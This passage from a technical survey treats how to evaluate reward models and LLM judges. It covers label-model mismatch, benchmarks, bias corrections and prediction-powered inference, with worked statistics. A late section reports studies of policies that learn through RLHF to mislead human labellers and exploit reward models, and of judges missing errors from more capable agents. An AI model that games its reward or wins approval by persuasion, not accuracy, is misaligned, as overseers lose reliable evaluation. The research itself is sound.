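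| Intervention | Target model | Labels closer to the target? | Learned reward better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, same game | Partial return | Yes | No, worse |
| Training, same game | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Training, new game | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
| Training, new game | Regret | No | Yes |
| Question only | Partial return | Slightly | Yes |
| Question only | Regret | Too little to rule out chance | Yes |

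Labels that followed the model more closely didn't always give a better reward. In the first row, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues blame the same ambiguity about constants that affected the earlier study. In the fourth row, they suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a new game tired people out. Each group had only nine or ten people, and the last column rests on a visual comparison of curves, so these results are suggestive at most.

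The most useful finding for an evaluator is that the question's wording affects the labels, so a reference fitted to them partly measures that wording. An evaluator can test for this by collecting two small sets of labels under different wordings, fitting a reference to each and checking whether the two references rank the policies in the same order.

A learner fails the mismatch test if it does well on its own labels but badly on labels from another plausible generator. Passing the test tells us only about the generators in the table, and researchers keep proposing new ones. For example, *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (Cho, Ju and colleagues, 2025) argues that the regret model treats all behaviour as if an optimal policy had produced it, and instead defines regret using the policy that did produce it. People may also choose in a way that no proposed model describes.

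### Known answers

When a program can check answers, an evaluator can test whether the reference scores right answers above wrong ones. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces Preference Proxy Evaluations, a benchmark for this. It has 2,555 prompts on mathematics, science, coding, general knowledge and following instructions. For each prompt, one of four language models wrote 32 responses, and a program marked each response right or wrong. The team left out most prompts that the model nearly always got right or nearly always got wrong.

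All 32 responses come from one model, so a reference can't succeed by recognising a stronger model's style. It visibly fails if it prefers right responses to wrong ones no more often than chance. It also fails if its picks are right less often when it chooses from more responses, as happened with many reward models on the coding tasks.

The benchmark also contains 16,038 pairs of responses from 20 language models, on which 6,120 Chatbot Arena users had voted. These pairs test agreement with people on ordinary requests, which have no answer key.

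To find out which scores on the benchmark matter, Frick and colleagues used nine reward models to train nine policies. They generated 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts with Llama 3.1 8B. For each reward model, they paired the response it ranked highest, as the winner, with a lower-ranked one, and trained a copy of Llama on the pairs with DPO. Chatbot Arena users then cast 12,190 blind votes comparing the trained policies with one another and with three models that had not been trained this way.

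| Reward model | Right answer preferred, average of five subjects | Right answer preferred, coding | Arena rating of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 69% | 68% | 1216 |
| Athene 8B | 62% | 62% | 1209 |
| InternLM2 7B | 60% | 44% | 1204 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 64% | 74% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 61% | 54% | 1189 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 61% | 52% | 1176 |
| Skywork Gemma 27B | 56% | 59% | 1173 |
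| InternLM2 20B | 63% | 58% | 1173 |
| Nemotron 340B | 61% | 49% | 1172 |

Llama was rated 1178 before this training, and each rating has a margin of error of about ten points. Four of the nine reward models, including the largest, therefore produced no detectable improvement. On the usual rating scale, the 44-point gap between the best and worst policies means users would prefer the best one 56% of the time.

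The average accuracy in the second column correlates with the ratings at about 0.6, but this falls to about 0.3 without Athene 70B. InternLM2 7B did worse than chance on coding, yet its policy came third. Arena users vote for more than correctness on checkable questions.

Accuracy on the human pairs predicted the ratings better than any score based on correctness. When the team judged each reward model by its weaker prompt categories instead of its average, the correlation rose to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one category during training. For these nine models, scores on the older benchmark RewardBench correlated negatively with the ratings.

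The team's overall correlation of 0.77 comes from only nine data points, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 0.2 to 0.95. The true figure is probably lower than 0.77, because the team compared many metrics and categories, and the best of many noisy correlations tends to be too high. The experiment also used only one base model and one training method.

Rank correlations, which measure whether a reward model puts the 20 language models in the same order as the voters do, predicted almost nothing. Accuracy on pairs matters more for training because a training reward has to choose between individual responses. A reference is used to rank policies, and errors on individual responses can cancel when the evaluator averages over thousands of prompts. Athene 70B agreed with only 67% of individual votes, but its ranking of the 20 models had a correlation of 0.93 with the voters' ranking.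 An evaluator should therefore also check the rank correlation, even though it is a poor guide to choosing a training reward.

That 0.93 applies to models not trained against Athene. Averaging cancels a reference's errors only if they don't all favour the same policy. Training a policy on a reward that shares those errors selects for answers the reference overrates, so a reference that passes a test on known answers may still overrate that policy.

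### Outputs of the trained policy

The earlier bound on true regret includes how much the reference overvalues the policy, averaged over the policy's own answers. A test on other models' answers can therefore miss this error entirely.

In experiments with known rewards, accuracy on a fixed test set only loosely predicts the outcome of training. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* trained ten reward models from the same base model, reversing a different share of the labels for each. Each model served in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 combinations. The paper compared each proxy's accuracy with the share of the attainable gold-score gain achieved by optimizing against that proxy. The rank correlation was 0.75 when the proxy picked the best of several answers and 0.61 when PPO trained the policy.

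Proxies with similar accuracy also behaved differently under heavy optimisation. With one gold model, the gold score hardly fell as the proxies picked from more answers, but with another it fell noticeably for nearly every proxy.

One result from the same experiments seems to count against testing on the policy's own outputs, but it used answers written before optimisation, and a trained policy writes different ones. The researchers rebuilt the test set from answers by Llama 3 8B, the model they were going to optimise. The correlation between accuracy and results fell from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-n and rose slightly, from 0.61 to 0.65, for PPO. The quality of the answers mattered more than which model wrote them. For PPO, the most informative pairs combined a very good answer with a middling one, probably because a policy after PPO writes mostly good answers and the proxy has to tell those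 apart.

#### What a fixed test set can't distinguish

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, prove a stronger result about attempts to correct a reward model. Suppose a developer finds that a reward model favours long answers and subtracts the effect of length. The correction may improve the trained policy, make it worse, or push it towards another bad habit. Lamparth and colleagues construct cases that differ only in the starting policy and lead to each of these outcomes. Every score on the fixed test set is the same across these cases, even if the developer knows the true reward of every answer in the set.

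A simple calculation shows why the starting policy matters. Suppose the reward adds w points per unit of length and is also linear in the answer's other features, and that these features have a joint Gaussian distribution in the starting policy's answers. The exponential formula for the optimal policy then shifts the average of each feature. Removing the length term therefore changes the average of any other feature f by

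$$-\frac{w}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}(\text{length}, f).$$

Let w and β be 1, and let length and expressed confidence each have a variance of 1. If the starting policy's longer answers tend to be less confident, with a correlation of −0.5, removing the reward for length raises average confidence by 0.5. If the correlation is zero, average confidence doesn't change. The formula also applies to quality, so if the policy's longer answers are usually its better ones, removing the reward for length lowers average quality. A test set of other models' answers doesn't show any of these covariances for the starting policy.

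Lamparth and colleagues observed a shift towards confidence in practice. They trained Llama 3.2 3B by reinforcement learning on a Skywork reward model, with and without a length penalty. The next table gives averages over four runs.

| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence the model expresses | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open factual questions | 56% | 41% |

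Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, so a developer who tracked only length and multiple-choice results would have called the penalty a success. Training without the penalty did not change confidence or factual accuracy, so the penalty caused the changes in both.

They also retested two published corrections by using corrected reward models to choose the best of several answers. One correction cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when they pooled answers to all prompts. But a policy chooses among answers to one prompt, and within prompts, four of the five reward models now favoured shorter answers. For three of those four, the new bias was larger than the old one. On a set of mathematics problems, one reward model's choices became 3.6 percentage points less accurate.

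Evaluators who adjust a reference for length or style face the same problem. According to a second theorem in the paper, they can tell the outcomes apart if they know the true reward and the other relevant features of outputs from policies trained before and after the correction. In practice, evaluators can only estimate the true reward, and they measure only the features they thought to include. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. They found that none of 30 papers on correcting such biases reported all the necessary evidence.

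#### Running the check

To check a reference on optimised outputs, an evaluator can save copies of the policy at several points in training and compare each with the starting policy on the same prompts. The evaluator then compares the win rate the reference predicts for each copy with the rate measured using human judgments or an answer key. With 100 comparisons, the measured rate has a standard error of about five points, so the evaluator can detect a gap of ten points or more. As in the comparisons of two judges, a gap that widens during training is a more serious failure than a constant one.

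Before any training, the evaluator can rehearse the test by letting the training reward pick the best of 4, 16 and 64 answers from the starting policy and checking the picks in the same way. The answers that the reference ranks highest are also worth checking. If those are poor, the best attainable score under the reference is too high, and the measured regret of every policy is wrong by the same amount.

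A pass applies only to the policy tested, with the amount of training it had at the time. Further training, or a different training reward, may lead to answers the reference hasn't been tested on. The test also can't show whether the reference undervalues good answers that none of the policies give.

### Reading a generator-by-learner table

The results of a mismatch test are easy to misread. The numbers in the next table are invented. Each is the share of the attainable gain in true reward that a policy achieves, so 0 is the starting policy and 1 is the optimum. The second learner allows for labellers who read long answers less carefully, and the third fits separate rewards to two groups of labellers and averages them.

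| Source of the labels | Bradley-Terry learner | Attention learner | Two-group learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry choices | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Uneven attention | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.58 |
| Two groups with different tastes | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| People taught the true reward | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.60 |

The diagonal of the simulated rows gives the matched results, 0.95, 0.88 and 0.70. Those results alone would favour the Bradley-Terry learner, but its result falls to between 0.55 and 0.64 when the labellers behave differently. The attention learner's result is only 0.04 lower than the Bradley-Terry learner's in the first row and 0.28 higher in the second.

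The two-group learner gets only 0.70 even when its model is correct. More labels of the same kind may not help, because decisive choices don't show how much each group gains.

Of the simulations, uneven attention comes closest to the pattern for real people in the bottom row, which is a reason to fit the reference with the attention learner. The match isn't exact, and people could produce similar numbers for some other reason. Small differences, such as 0.91 against 0.90, mean nothing unless they persist when the experimenter repeats the runs with new labels.

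All of this depends on scoring the policies under the true reward. With enough labels, the Bradley-Terry learner would score close to 1.00 in every row if we instead used a Bradley-Terry reference fitted to that row's labels.

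## Correcting the reference with a small sample of human labels

An evaluator can correct a reference that overrates a policy instead of discarding the reference. If people label a small random sample of the policy's outputs, the evaluator can use it to estimate the reference's average error, then subtract that error from the reference's score on a much larger sample. The corrected score is only as trustworthy as the human labels, and it is often little more precise than an estimate from those labels alone.

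### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced the general form of this correction for sciences where measurements are scarce and machine predictions are plentiful. The correction gives valid confidence intervals whatever model makes the predictions.

Suppose the evaluator wants a policy's win rate, the share of prompts on which people prefer its output to the starting policy's. A judge predicts each verdict. The judge can be a language model or a fitted reward, which "prefers" whichever output it scores higher. Let s be 1 if the human labeller prefers the policy's output and 0 otherwise, and let s̃ be the judge's verdict on the same pair. The judge scores N outputs that nobody labels, plus n outputs that people do label. The estimate is

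$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde s_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(s_j-\tilde s_j\big).$$

The first term is the judge's win rate on the large sample, and the second is the average gap between people and judge on the small one. If both samples come at random from the same outputs, the judge's average error cancels and the expected value is the human win rate. The variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}\,\hat\theta = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\tilde s)}{N} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(s-\tilde s)}{n}.$$

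With many judged outputs, the first part of the variance is negligible. The second part depends on how often the judge and the labellers disagree, and it can exceed Var(s)/n, the variance of an estimate from the human labels alone. A poor judge can therefore make the estimate less precise than using no judge.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solved this problem by giving the judge a weight λ:

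$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar s_{\text{labelled}} + \lambda\,\big(\bar{\tilde s}_{\text{unlabelled}} - \bar{\tilde s}_{\text{labelled}}\big).$$

A weight of 1 gives the plain correction and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. Any fixed weight leaves the estimate unbiased, so the evaluator can choose the one with the smallest variance:

$$\lambda^{\ast} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(s,\tilde s)}{(1+n/N)\,\mathrm{Var}(\tilde s)}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}\,\hat\theta_{\lambda^{\ast}} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(s)}{n}\left(1-\frac{\rho^2}{1+n/N}\right),$$

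where ρ is the correlation between the human and the judge's verdicts. With this weight the variance is never larger than that of the labels alone. In practice, the evaluator has to estimate the weight from the labelled sample, so the guarantee holds only approximately when that sample is small.

### A worked correction

Suppose a judge gives a policy a win rate of 62% on 10,000 outputs. People label another 400, drawn at random from the same policy and prompts, and the judge scores those too.

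| | People prefer the policy | People prefer the starting policy |
|---|---|---|
| Judge prefers the policy | 46% | 15% |
| Judge prefers the starting policy | 8% | 31% |

On these 400 outputs, the win rate is 61% by the judge's labels and 54% by the human labels, so the judge overestimates it by seven points. The plain correction adds this difference to the judge's 62% win rate on the 10,000 outputs, giving 62 + (54 − 61) = 55%. The difference between the human and judge labels, s − s̃, is −1 in 15% of cases and +1 in 8%, so its variance is 0.23 − 0.07² = 0.225. The variance of the corrected estimate is then 0.236/10,000 + 0.225/400, and its standard error is 2.42 points.

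For the tuned version, the covariance of the two verdicts is 0.46 − 0.54 × 0.61 = 0.131 and the variance of the judge's verdicts is 0.238. Their ratio gives a weight of about 0.55, or 0.53 after the small adjustment for n/N. The judge's average verdict was one percentage point lower on the labelled sample than on the large one, which suggests that the labelled sample happened to be slightly unfavourable to the policy. The tuned estimate is therefore about half a percentage point above the human figure.

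| Method | Estimated win rate | Standard error, points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 62% | 0.49 | 61.0% to 63.0% |
| Human labels alone | 54% | 2.49 | 49.1% to 58.9% |
| Plain correction | 55% | 2.42 | 50.3% to 59.7% |
| Tuned correction | 54.5% | 2.12 | 50.4% to 58.7% |

The judge's interval is the narrowest and almost certainly wrong. Both corrections remove the judge's bias, but the plain one is hardly more precise than the 400 human labels alone, while the tuned one is as precise as about 554 labels. Of the three intervals that use human labels, only the two corrected ones exclude an even split, and they barely do. An evaluator who tried all the methods and reported whichever showed an improvement would claim too many improvements, so evaluators have to choose the method before seeing the results.

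The correction works for any average over the policy's own outputs. For example, if people rate outputs on a numerical scale, the same formula estimates the policy's average true reward, which removes the overvaluation term from the earlier bound on true regret. The other term, the reference's undervaluation of an optimal policy, remains because nobody can sample from that policy, so a corrected win rate is much easier to obtain than a corrected regret.

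### How many labels a judge can save

The saving in the example is typical, and a better formula would not increase it much. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that no unbiased estimator can have a smaller variance than the tuned correction when verdicts are binary and the evaluator samples outputs uniformly at random. A judge therefore multiplies the effective number of human labels by at most

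$$\tau_{\max} \le \frac{1}{1-\rho^2},$$

however many outputs it scores.

Their main theorem concerns policies at least as good as the judge. Let b be the policy's true score, such as its accuracy, and let the agreement be the share of outputs on which the judge's verdict matches the true one. If the agreement is at least 0.5 and no higher than b, then ρ² is at most 0.5, and the judge can at best double the effective number of labels. A judge that marks every output correct has an agreement of exactly b, so the theorem covers judges that match the truth no more often than this trivial one.

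Such judges can still be useful. Suppose a policy is right 90% of the time, and the judge rejects all of its wrong answers along with an equal number of right ones. The agreement is 90%, ρ² is 0.44 and the factor is 1.8. But another judge with 90% agreement could save no labels. If a policy is right 94.7% of the time and the judge accepts a random 94.7% of its answers, the two agree on about 90% of outputs and the judge has no bias, but its verdicts carry no information. An evaluator therefore can't use the agreement rate alone to determine how many labels the judge will save, or to rule out a large bias. Dorner and colleagues showed that a judge with agreement r can misstate a policy's score by up to 1 − r in either direction.

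The factor of two does not apply automatically to win rates. In the worked example, the agreement is 77% and the policy's score is 54%, so the theorem's condition fails and only the general limit holds. With ρ² at 0.289, the factor is 1.41 with unlimited judging and 1.38 with 10,000 outputs. To reach a standard error of one percentage point, the evaluator would need about 1,880 labels with the judge and 2,484 without it.

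Disagreement among people also limits how much a judge can help. If two labellers agree on 73% of comparisons, as OpenAI's contractors did for InstructGPT, and the win rate is close to even, then no judge's score can have a squared correlation above 2 × 0.73 − 1 = 0.46 with a single label. Even a judge that predicted the exact share of people who would prefer each output could increase the effective number of labels by a factor of only 1.85. Having several people label each output would raise this limit but require more labels.

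Experiments agree with the theory. Dorner and colleagues computed the limit on the factor by which a judge can reduce the number of human labels needed. They used multiple-choice questions, with one model's answers in place of the answer key, and a chatbot benchmark, with GPT-4 in place of expert labellers. With binary verdicts, the limit stayed below two except when the strongest judges assessed Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model. Letting the judge report probabilities raised it slightly. The theorem allows larger savings where checking an answer is much easier than producing it. If the judge makes a fraction ε of the policy's mistakes, the limit rises to 2/ε.

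The saving can also be zero. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compared model judges with workers who rated AI outputs for their own occupations. The best judge-based predictions explained 8.5% of the variation in individual ratings, which caps the saving factor at about 1.09. Judge-assisted estimates had almost no bias, but they typically varied as much as estimates from labels alone, and their intervals were wider at every budget. A single constant fitted to the workers' ratings without the judge had a similarly small average error, so a small bias does not show that the judge's scores are informative.

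### Accepting some bias for more precision

An older method, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, corrects the judge's reported win rate using its error rates. In the worked example, the judge recognises 85% of the outputs people prefer (46 of 54) and wrongly credits the policy with 33% of those they don't (15 of 46). If the true win rate is θ, the judge should report 0.85θ + 0.33(1 − θ). Setting this equal to the judge's 0.62 gives a θ of about 56%. A rough calculation puts the standard error at 4.0 points, much worse than the 2.49 points from the human labels alone, because solving for θ means dividing by the gap between the two rates. The smaller this gap, called Youden's J (0.53 here), the more it magnifies the noise. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the conditions under which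 prediction-powered estimates have strictly smaller variance than this kind of correction in large samples.

Limiting the error rates to plausible values makes the method more stable. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate the policy's score and the two error rates together by maximum likelihood, but keep each rate within a range that the labelled data support. With their default 75% intervals, the ranges in the worked example would be about 82% to 88% for recognised wins and 29% to 37% for false wins. On two tasks, detecting toxic comments and estimating how often a model gives unsafe answers, these limits lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9%. Grouping outputs by the judge's confidence and fitting each group separately lowered it by up to about 30%. These reductions are equivalent to having roughly 10% and 43% more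 labels, and they were largest when labels were scarce.

This method can be biased. Shen and colleagues proved that fixing the error rates at slightly wrong values causes a bias that doesn't shrink with more data, while the gain in precision does. With 100 labels, the method can therefore be more accurate than an unbiased one, but with 10,000 it can be less accurate. Their proof doesn't cover the error-rate ranges they use in practice, which come from the same labels as the fit.

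Evaluators can also reduce the number of human labels they need by choosing which outputs people label. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) estimates how closely a judge's scores track human scores. It draws 20 random subsets of the outputs and sends people the one on which the judge's agreement with other models is closest to its agreement with them on the full set. Across 15 datasets, this needed 32.5% fewer annotations than random selection. However, the method gives up unbiasedness and assumes that a subset typical for models is also typical for people. Models from different developers share many errors, so an evaluator looking for those errors has reason to prefer a random sample.

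*Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) tests whether a new version of a model is worse than the old one, and uses human labels only for cases where the two versions disagree. A judge may direct more labels towards suspicious cases, as long as every disagreement keeps a minimum chance of selection and the choice never depends on the label itself. Under these conditions, a bad judge wastes labels but can't invalidate the conclusion. The method saves labels by skipping cases where both versions give the same answer, so it would save few for policies that write free text and seldom produce identical outputs.

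### Correcting for length and other known biases

Many evaluators try to avoid human labels by removing a bias they know about. If a judge favours long answers, they add a length term to the Bradley-Terry model, fit it to the judge's comparisons and subtract its effect. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) showed that the comparisons don't determine how large that effect is.

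Let θᵢ be the quality of answer i, xᵢ its length and c the judge's preference for length. The comparisons reveal only the total, θᵢ + cxᵢ, so when longer answers in a dataset are also better, the comparisons can't show whether the judge favors length or quality. More comparisons don't help. When Xu and colleagues used 26 times as many, the likelihood remained exactly flat in c. Software still reports an estimate because the fit includes a prior that quality and length are unrelated, which determines the estimate.

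The correction works where the belief it relies on is true and otherwise does harm. LLMBar, the first dataset in the next table, contains pairs in which the worse answer looks attractive. The table shows agreement with human verdicts for LLMBar and, for the other two datasets, the share of the truly best answers that the ranking puts at the top.

| Dataset | Source of the true ranking | Before correction | After correction |
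|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, one adversarial subset | People | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| LLMBar, natural pairs | People | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| SummEval, summaries | People | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Nectar, chatbot answers | GPT-4 | 0.58 | 0.52 |

On SummEval, people gave longer summaries higher scores, so subtracting length removed something they valued. On Nectar, the ranking came from GPT-4, which tends to rank detailed responses higher. The correction there may have removed real quality, or it may have removed a bias that the judge shares with GPT-4's ranking. The score would drop in either case, so the drop doesn't show which one happened. The correction that succeeded on LLMBar used human verdicts to estimate the effect of length, so its success is weaker evidence for label-free correction than it seems.

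Xu and colleagues propose two remedies. The first is to collect a few trusted comparisons and apply the correction only if it agrees with them at least as well as the uncorrected ranking does. With ten or more such comparisons, this rule never enabled a harmful correction in their tests, although the data are consistent with a failure rate of up to 6%. The rule also blocked many valid corrections. With 40 comparisons, it allowed the correction in only 59% of the cases where length was irrelevant. The second remedy is to show the judge a short and a long version of the same content, so that any preference between them must come from the wording. The evaluator can then estimate c without a prior, but only if the extra words add nothing of value.

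Telling the judge to ignore a feature has drawbacks too. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 chose a slightly less specific answer with citations over a plain one in 50.5% of cases. Strict instructions to ignore citations reduced this to zero. But stricter instructions also led judges to declare ties between answers of clearly different quality, including pairs from a set in which two annotators both preferred the plain answer in 91 of 100 cases. Accuracy on obviously right and wrong answers stayed at 93% or more, so a check that used only such answers would have missed this problem.

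A different approach limits the effect of a bias without estimating its direction. In *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026) measure how much a judge's scores move after reformatting or similar irrelevant changes to the answers. They then shrink the scores towards a central value and add random noise, so that such a change is unlikely to move the results by more than a set amount. The adjusted rankings had a correlation of 61% to 99% with the originals.

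This guarantee is narrower than the title suggests. It covers only changes no larger than those the evaluator measured, on one fixed set of answers. The theorem sets an upper limit on the noise but no lower limit, so most of the protection comes from the shrinking, which reduces real differences between answers as well as false ones. The correlations measure the judge's agreement with its own earlier judgments, not with people. Feuer and colleagues acknowledge that their "ideal judgment" need not be correct, and a judge that rewards confident falsehoods in every format would pass.

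### Why each policy needs its own labels

Prediction-powered inference assumes that the labelled and unlabelled outputs come from the same distribution. Labels on the starting policy's outputs, or on those of last month's version, measure the judge's error on different text. Suppose the policy in the worked example goes through another round of training, and the judge's win rate rises from 62% to 68% while the human win rate rises from 55% to 56%. An evaluator who reuses the old correction of seven points will report 61%, an improvement of six points when the real improvement is one. The evaluator cannot tell from the old labels that the judge's error has grown from seven points to twelve.

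Correcting a new version's score with old error rates can make it even less accurate. Li (2026) proved in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* that the error in the corrected score is δ/J, where δ is the amount by which the changed error rates shift the judge's verdicts and J is the old Youden index. If the new policy sounds more confident and the judge wrongly credits it with five percentage points more of its losing outputs, the judge's score for a policy with a true win rate of 56% rises by 0.05 × 0.44 = 2.2 points. Dividing by the example's J of 0.53 increases this error to 4.2 points.

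Li measured the size of the problem using coding agents, whose work a program can test. Three judges read the code changes that successive versions of an agent had made for 250 real software issues, and the tests supplied the reference result. Across 20 pairs of versions and three judges, a change in the judge's error rates measurably distorted 32 of the 60 comparisons. In eight, the judge's verdicts alone would have established an improvement that the tests could not. Correcting with the previous version's error rates raised the average error of a comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points. The judges also accepted failed changes more often when more capable agents had written them. This pattern is observational, but it fits the concern that a policy's remaining mistakes become harder for the judge to spot as training improves the policy.

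Two other studies found similar failures. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), a judge marked biology answers from two models. Its Youden index was 0.38 for one model and 0.09 for the other, so a single set of error rates could not describe both. A comparison that shared calibration labels between the models ranked them in the wrong order with high confidence. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) calibrated GPT-4o mini as a judge on programs by GPT-4o, then checked whether the calibration held for other policies. The calibration failed for programs by GPT-4o mini itself. Using calibrations that had failed this check made the errors two to three times as large.

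Fresh labels are necessary even if the judge never changes. Some teams monitor a judge by giving it the same labelled outputs every month. This detects changes in the judge, but as Li points out, it can't detect a new kind of output that the judge was always wrong about. To detect that, the team has to draw a new random sample of outputs after each round of training and have people label it.

Comparing two policies on the same prompts usually weakens the judge's contribution. Both policies tend to succeed on easy prompts and fail on hard ones, so a judge that is good at recognising easy prompts helps little with the difference between them. Li shows that, if the judge treats the policies alike and their variances are equal, the judge's gain changes as follows:

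$$\tau_{\text{difference}} - 1 = (\tau_{\text{single}}-1)\,\frac{1-r}{1-r_\varepsilon}.$$

Here r is the correlation between the two policies' results on the same prompt, and r_ε is the correlation between the judge's errors on them. If the factor for a single policy is 1.41, r is 0.5 and r_ε is 0.2, the factor for the difference is 1.26. In the coding data, adding the judge to 80 labelled tasks narrowed the interval by only 5%, about as much as labelling nine more tasks would have.

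### When the labellers share the error

All of these methods treat the human label as the truth. Prediction-powered inference converges to the result the labellers would give if they judged every output, so it removes only the errors that the judge makes and the labellers don't. If the labellers also prefer the confident answer to the correct one, the correction will leave that error in place. Suppose that in the worked example careful experts would give the policy a win rate of 48%. The tuned estimate would still be 54.5%, and more labels from the same people would narrow the interval around it.

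Training could produce such errors because a policy that learns from human approval can gain approval by becoming more convincing instead of more accurate. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on this. People had three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answer about a long story, or its solution to a programming problem, was correct. After preference training, the models were better at convincing them but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the stories and 18.3% on the programs.

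Those figures are no longer good evidence of how large the effect is in ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable, and that the reward model had not seen the stories. The policy could not learn to answer correctly, and the reward model could not reward it for doing so, so persuasion was the main thing left to learn. In the one setting they repeated, with a newer model and full stories, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training and the exploitation of the reward model disappeared.

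Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, and they accept that optimising for approval creates an incentive to mislead. Their result suggests that this incentive has the most influence when the policy cannot work out the truth or the scorer lacks the information to check it. Labellers who judge a long technical answer in a few minutes are in much the same position as a reward model that was not given the story.

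*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined two preference datasets for annotators whose answers were inconsistent. Removing these annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and moved average ratings by over 13 points on a 100-point scale. Removing random noise would have left the averages about the same, so inconsistent labels can bias a result. This doesn't show that the remaining annotators are right, since filtering also changes whose opinions count.

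Human labels can also pick up the judge's errors if annotators see its verdicts. For *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of how language models treat the two sides of international conflicts, annotators checked assessments made by an earlier judge. The paper treats their labels as anchored on that judge, and those where they changed its assessment as the least affected. Anchored labels understate the gap between people and the judge, which is the gap the correction relies on. Annotators should therefore not see the judge's verdict or know which output came from the new policy.

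An evaluator can test the labellers as well as the judge. On prompts whose answers can be checked with a program or a source document, the evaluator can measure how often labellers accept wrong answers from the starting policy and from the trained one. A higher rate for the trained policy means that its human win rate comes partly from persuasion. On other prompts, more time, access to sources and expert labellers all help, but they make each label more expensive.

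The same formula can combine cheap and expensive labels, with ordinary labellers taking the judge's place. Suppose experts and ordinary labellers both assess another 100 outputs from the worked example. The ordinary labellers give the policy a win rate of 55% and the experts 49%, because 12 outputs win only with the ordinary labellers and 6 win only with the experts. Subtracting the six-point difference from the tuned estimate gives 48.5%, with a standard error of 4.7 points. The experts' 100 labels alone would have given 49% with a standard error of 5.0 points, so the 400 ordinary labels and more than 10,000 judge verdicts add very little precision. The 95% interval runs from about 39% to 58%, so the evaluator can no longer tell whether the policy has improved.

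Expert labels don't correct errors that the experts make too. They also don't recover information that a choice leaves out, such as how much each person gains from the answer they prefer.
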